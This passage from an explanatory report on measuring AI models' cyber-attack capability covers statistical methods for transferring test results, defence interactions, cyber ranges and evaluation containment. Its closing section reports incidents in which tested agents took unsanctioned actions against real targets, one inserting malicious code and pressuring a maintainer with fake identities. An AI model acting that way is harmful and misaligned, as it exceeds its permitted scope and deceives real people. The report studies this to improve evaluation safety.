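Adding a variable to the diagram sometimes makes the needed data easier to collect. Suppose responses differ only in how quickly staff isolate infected machines. If the tester records response time as a separate variable, the node points at response time instead of $y$, and a drill can measure response time. This fails if the responses also differ in other ways. For example, if a team is just as fast but isolates the wrong machines, the diagram still needs a node pointing at $y$.

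The easiest data to collect may not settle the claim. In the earlier network example, attacks succeeded against 80% of unpatched networks and 40% of patched ones without monitoring. Suppose 5% of the hardened networks are unpatched, between 60% and 80% are both patched and monitored, and attacks succeed against 5% to 30% of the patched and monitored networks. The manager will accept an overall attack success rate of up to 30%.

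| What the manager knows | Possible overall success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither figure | 14% to 36% |
| The monitored share is 70% (from a survey) | 17.5% to 35% |
| Attacks on monitored networks succeed 15% of the time (from tests) | 22% to 27% |

The survey costs less, but only the tests bring the whole range below 30%. The manager could see which data are worth buying by working out the ranges for several possible findings beforehand.

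When the mix is the only difference, a survey is enough. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) corrects for such a difference in evaluations where people rate a chatbot's answers. Paid raters may be younger and more educated than the people who will use the chatbot. The method predicts ratings with a model and reweights the rated sample to resemble the intended population. Its estimate is valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough.

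The same calculation works for networks. Suppose a crude model predicts success rates of 70%, 40% and 20% for the three groups of networks, while the tests found 80%, 40% and 10%. Weighted by each group's share of the hardened population, the predictions average 27.5%. The differences between the test results and the predictions, weighted the same way, average −6.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 21%, which is right. If the predictions had been correct, the differences would have averaged zero within each group, and wrong weights would have done no harm. But Guerdan and colleagues assume that people with the same features would rate the same content alike in both populations. For attacks, the equivalent assumption is that there is no selection node at $y$.

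### Combining partial experiments

Often no single study supplies everything required by the transport formula. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, extend their theory to several studies from different populations, each of which may include experiments on only some of the variables. Researchers usually combine studies by averaging their results, weighted by precision. Bareinboim and Pearl object that this tends to blur the differences in design that make each study informative.

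Their method draws a selection diagram for each study and uses only the information the study shares with the population of interest. Several limited experiments can together determine an effect that no subset of them could. If their algorithm finds no way to combine the studies, larger samples won't help.

As an invented example, suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model could take over the networks of a group of hospitals, starting from outside. Three studies each cover part of the attack:

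- In an exercise at the hospitals, imitation phishing emails give the testers a foothold 30% of the time.
- On a range that copies the hospitals' systems but has no defenders, the model always takes over once inside. Half of its runs take 5 hours and half take 15.
- In drills at the hospitals, staff isolate a simulated intruder within 5 hours 40% of the time, and within 15 hours 80% of the time.

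The combined estimate is

$$30\% \times (0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 20\%) = 12\%.$$

Getting this figure did not require letting an AI model take over a hospital. The studies measure different steps, so averaging their results would have been meaningless.

The estimate assumes that staff respond to the model as quickly as to the simulated intruder, and that hospitals that are easy to enter respond no more slowly than the others. Suppose the second assumption is false. At half of the hospitals, attackers gain a foothold 50% of the time, and staff isolate an intruder within 5 hours only 20% of the time and within 15 hours 60% of the time. At the other half, the figures are 10%, 60% and 100%. The averages are the same as before, but the true success rate is 16%. Running the phishing exercise and the drill at the same hospitals, and multiplying the results hospital by hospital, would reveal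 the difference.

Bareinboim and Pearl also explain how an experiment on one variable can reveal the effect of another that nobody can set directly. Doctors can't set a patient's cholesterol, but they can randomise diet. Randomising diet reveals cholesterol's effect on heart disease if diet affects the disease only through cholesterol and if, once diet is randomised, no hidden factor causes both cholesterol and the disease.

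A tester likewise can't order a security team to notice an attack, but can randomly vary how sensitive the alarms are. Adding a second person to the night shift would be a worse choice, because that person might also help stop the intruder. Even with the alarms, the tester would have to account for the team's quality, as in the earlier example.

### Switching defences on and off

A factorial test measures how defences work together by switching them on and off in combination. Three defences give $2^3 = 8$ configurations. Suppose a tester attacks the same network in all eight and finds these success rates (again invented):

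| Defences switched on | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Patching | 80% |
| Network separation | 80% |
| Monitoring with a response team | 75% |
| Patching and separation | 70% |
| Patching and monitoring | 65% |
| Separation and monitoring | 20% |
| All three | 15% |

A tester who tried one defence at a time would see only the first four rows. They would predict a success rate of 55% with all three switched on if they subtracted each defence's effect from 90%, or 59% if they multiplied the ratios. The true rate is 15%, because separation slows the attacker enough for the response team to step in. Monitoring lowers the success rate by 15 points without separation and by 55 to 60 points with it, an interaction that testing one defence at a time cannot reveal.

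The factorial test also uses attempts more efficiently. If the tester makes ten attempts in each configuration, 40 have patching and 40 don't, so all 80 help measure patching's average effect. Spreading 80 attempts over the first four rows would leave only 20 with patching to compare with 20 without any defence, which roughly doubles the variance of the estimate. The tester can also use the results for each configuration to calculate the success rate for any mix of them.

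The number of configurations doubles with each extra defence, so seven defences would give 128. Engineers often test a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations instead, but this can give misleading estimates. If the tester ran only the four configurations with one or three defences switched on, the usual calculation would show patching lowering the success rate by 30 points, when its average effect is about 9. This happens because those four configurations can't distinguish patching's effect from the joint effect of separation and monitoring.

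AISI strengthened Zero Energy in many ways at once, so we can't tell from the results how much each defence slowed the models down. Rerunning the range with some defences switched off would take far less work than building another network. But the reruns would measure how the defences interact on only one network, and a bank's response team may work quite differently with the same equipment.

### Which networks to test

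Testers tend to use networks that they already have or can easily build. If they can choose among candidates, they should pick ones that together represent the networks they won't test. Egami and Lee (2024), in *Designing Multi-Site Studies for External Validity*, propose a method called synthetic purposive sampling. It chooses a set of sites $C$ so that a weighted average of the chosen sites closely matches the features of each site left out. In simplified form, it minimises

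$$\sum_{k \notin C} \Big\| X_k - \sum_{s \in C} w_{ks} X_s \Big\|^2,$$

where $X_k$ lists the features of site $k$, and the weights $w_{ks}$ are never negative and add up to one for each omitted site.

Suppose six networks monitor 0%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% of their machines, and the tester can attack only two. The least monitored networks are the most convenient, but a weighted average of the 0% and 20% networks reaches at most 20% monitoring, which is 80 points short of the fully monitored network. A weighted average of the 0% and 100% networks can match the monitoring level of any of the others exactly. For instance, equal weights give 50%.

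Attacks may succeed at different rates even on networks with matching features. The half-monitored network might be nearly as easy to attack as the unmonitored one if intruders can stay on unmonitored machines. A third test, on a partly monitored network, would check this.

In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) choose the sites whose results are expected to lead to the best policies elsewhere, given prior beliefs about how effects vary. Using data from South Asia, they found that policies based on experiments at the best sites were much more efficient than those based on experiments at randomly chosen sites or at the sites with the largest expected effects.

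This is a good reason not to test only where a model is most likely to succeed. Testing a bank is more useful than testing a hospital if the bank would change its plans after the model succeeded, while the hospital would buy the same protection whatever the test found. But the choice of target depends on the tester's prior beliefs, so a tester who wrongly believes that all banks are similar will test too few of them.

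### How many runs on each network

Suppose a tester can do only 80 runs. If all of them are on one network and 32 succeed, the model's success rate on that network is probably between 29% and 52%. As with the runs on Zero Energy, that interval doesn't apply to other networks.

A multilevel model treats each network's success rate $\theta_s$ as a draw from a wider population:

$$\log\frac{\theta_s}{1-\theta_s} = \mu + u_s, \qquad u_s \sim N(0, \tau^2).$$

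Here $\mu$ describes a typical network, and $\tau$ measures how much networks differ. Using the logarithm of the odds keeps predicted success rates between 0% and 100%. If the typical rate is 40%, $\tau$ determines the range in which a new network's rate will probably fall.

| How much networks differ ($\tau$) | Range containing 95% of networks |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27% to 55% |
| 1 | 9% to 83% |
| 2 | 1% to 97% |

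Eighty runs on one network can't show which row applies, but ten runs on each of eight networks give some idea. Results of 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5 successes would suggest that the networks are alike. Results of 0, 0, 0, 1, 7, 8, 8 and 8 also add up to 32, but no network is close to the average of 4.

A proper prediction interval for a new network is wider than the table's ranges because it includes the uncertainty about $\mu$. If the tester knew that $\tau$ was 1, and the typical rate again came out at 40%, the interval would run from about 7% to 85% with eight networks and from 4% to 92% with one. So testing eight networks mainly helps by showing how much they differ. Even eight give only a rough estimate of $\tau$, and that uncertainty widens the interval further.

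The tested networks must also include hardened ones, because variation among soft networks is a poor guide to them. The tester can then add a term for each defence to the model, which narrows the interval if the defences explain much of the variation.

Cost affects how to divide the runs. If preparing a network costs $c_n$ and each run costs $c_r$, the average success rate is most precise for a given budget when the number of runs per network is about

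$$R = \sqrt{\frac{c_n}{c_r} \cdot \frac{E[\theta_s(1-\theta_s)]}{\operatorname{Var}(\theta_s)}}.$$

Suppose each network costs \$20,000 to prepare and each run costs \$200. If the average success rate is 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across networks, the best number of runs per network is about 23. If the standard deviation is 30 points, it drops to about 13, because testing an additional network is more informative when networks vary more.

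AISI has released two tools for this kind of analysis. HiBayES fits multilevel models to AI evaluations, and optstop continues tests where the results are uncertain and stops them where the estimates are precise or stable enough. Evaluators could use the runs saved on one network to test another.

### What open ranges allow

Most researchers can't afford to build several realistic networks, but they can now use a public set. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides eight ranges with 156 machines in total, and software that resets the networks and checks which machines a model has broken into. Each range mixes the machines on the intended attack path with decoys and supporting services. The release also includes 15 web applications with 110 flaws.

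| Range | Machines | On the attack path | Separate subnetworks | Attacker must evade defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 5 | 7 | No |
| 2 | 18 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 23 | 6 | 6 | No |
| 4 | 22 | 6 | 6 | No |
| 5 | 20 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| 7 | 18 | 3 | 4 | No |
| 8 | 19 | 6 | 4 | Yes |

(The last column follows the list of techniques that Liu and colleagues give for each range.)

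Some ranges have anti-virus software, and in some an AI agent plays a defender who reacts to suspicious behaviour such as repeated failed logins.

Liu and colleagues ran six AI systems three times on each range. The best, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, achieved 31.7% of the possible break-ins. The best systems took over nearly the whole network in some ranges but got no further than the entry point in others. The 31.7% would therefore be a poor prediction for a ninth range, and a multilevel model would give a very wide interval for that range.

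Runs on the same range also varied a lot. In one attempt on range 1, GPT-5.5 used a standard tool and failed to break into a machine, but in another it wrote its own exploit and succeeded.

The researchers then gave the systems hints. A map of the network raised GPT-5.5's score only slightly, to 32.5%, but details of the weaknesses raised it to 46.3%. An attack with inside knowledge is therefore a separate test condition, and results for an outsider will understate what an attacker with that knowledge can do. The systems also wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, which suggests that decoys may slow them down.

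Low scores on these ranges are weak evidence that a model is harmless, since each run was limited to two hours, far less than the Astra models needed on Zero Energy. Liu and colleagues also left out twelve runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. Excluding them is reasonable for estimating what the model could do without safeguards, but it overstates the danger from attackers who have to use the public version.

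The ranges with defences also differ from the others in size and layout, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of the defences. Because the set is open, other researchers can switch defences on and off in the same range and run newer models. They could also predict results on a held-out range from the others and report the error. But one team built all eight ranges, and none covers cloud accounts or Windows domains, which many companies use to manage staff logins. Developers could train future models on the published material, so testers need some private ranges to check whether high scores depend on having seen that material.

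### Grading the evidence

An evaluator who lacks the data for a transport formula can still grade how well a test supports a claim. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose fifteen dimensions for test environments, such as network realism, timing, the quality of the records, and evidence that results transfer from simulation to reality. Each gets a grade of Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent. If there isn't enough evidence for a grade, it counts as Absent. For a claim $D$, the overall grade is

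$$L(D) = \min_{d \in \mathrm{Rel}(D)} e(d),$$

where $e(d)$ is the grade on dimension $d$, and $\mathrm{Rel}(D)$ contains every dimension whose failure would by itself invalidate the claim.

One example from Singh and colleagues is software that detects attacks at a water plant. Researchers can test it on a physical testbed with real controllers, good records and a realistic network, so several dimensions are Strong. But another plant may have different equipment and face different attacks, so a claim that the software would protect that plant is only Weak. A narrower claim about the tested plant and the recorded attacks can get a higher grade. None of the families of test environment they graded reached Strong on transfer from simulation to reality.

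The rule prevents a strong result on one dimension from hiding a gap on another, and shows what to measure next. For a claim about staffed networks, Zero Energy's lack of a security team would keep the grade low no matter how many runs AISI added. But two claims with the same grade can have very different errors. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the grade isn't a probability, and that a grade of Strong on every dimension doesn't prove a claim. A manager deciding whether the risk exceeds 25% would learn more from bounds, when the data allow them.

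### Predicting before testing

The evaluator should record the prediction before the final test, whichever extra data they collect. Otherwise, they can easily choose a scale or list of defences that happens to fit the result. The final test can also reveal an error in the diagram. If the two populations differ only in their mix of configurations, attacks should succeed equally often on patched, monitored networks in both. Suppose attacks on such networks succeeded 10% of the time in the earlier tests, but five out of ten succeed on one in the population of interest. If the true rate for that network were 10%, the chance of five or more successes would be only 0.2%, so the evaluator should look for a selection node missing from the diagram.

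Ten failures would be much less informative, because they would happen 35% of the time if the true success rate was 10%, and 82% of the time if it was 2%. Networks with the same configuration can differ, so the evaluator should test several before concluding that the diagram is right or wrong for the whole group.

### Confidentiality, cost and containment

Organisations may refuse to share their configurations and response times, but this is less of an obstacle with the transport formula because each side can calculate its part separately. A tester can give a hospital the success rate for each configuration, and the hospital can weight those rates by its own inventory without disclosing it. The hospital can also keep its detection rates and response times private if its own staff run the drills. But publishing the success rates would show attackers which configurations are weakest, so testers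 may have to share them privately.

Cost limits the number of hardened networks more than the number of runs, as Zero Energy showed. Live tests add the cost of supervision and the risk of interrupting services, so a hospital may agree to a drill but refuse a full attack.

Safety has become a more serious limit on this kind of testing. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted an existing cyber range and a new one. AISI had given the models internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer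 refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and changing how it designs evaluations.

Other testers have accidentally given models internet access. OpenAI reports that a model in a misconfigured test run by Irregular reached the internet and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that unintended internet access led some models to take offensive actions in the real world. WDEZ reports that Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks after similar incidents.

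Removing internet access for containment makes a test less realistic because it also removes tools and information that a real attacker would have. The result may therefore understate the danger. An offline copy of common software and documentation would replace some of these resources. Testers could also measure how much internet access helps on harmless tasks, though the benefit might differ in an attack.

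The conflict is probably worst for hardened targets. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, although some of its agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. A range without a planted weakness may be nearly impossible, so the most informative tests for hardened targets may also need the strictest containment.

Poor containment can spoil the measurements as well. During the incident, one agent left behind accounts and files that later agents used, so the runs were no longer independent. Real-time monitoring can prevent this, but it may stop a run that would have succeeded. Testers should count stopped runs separately, because recording them as failures would make the model look less capable than it is.
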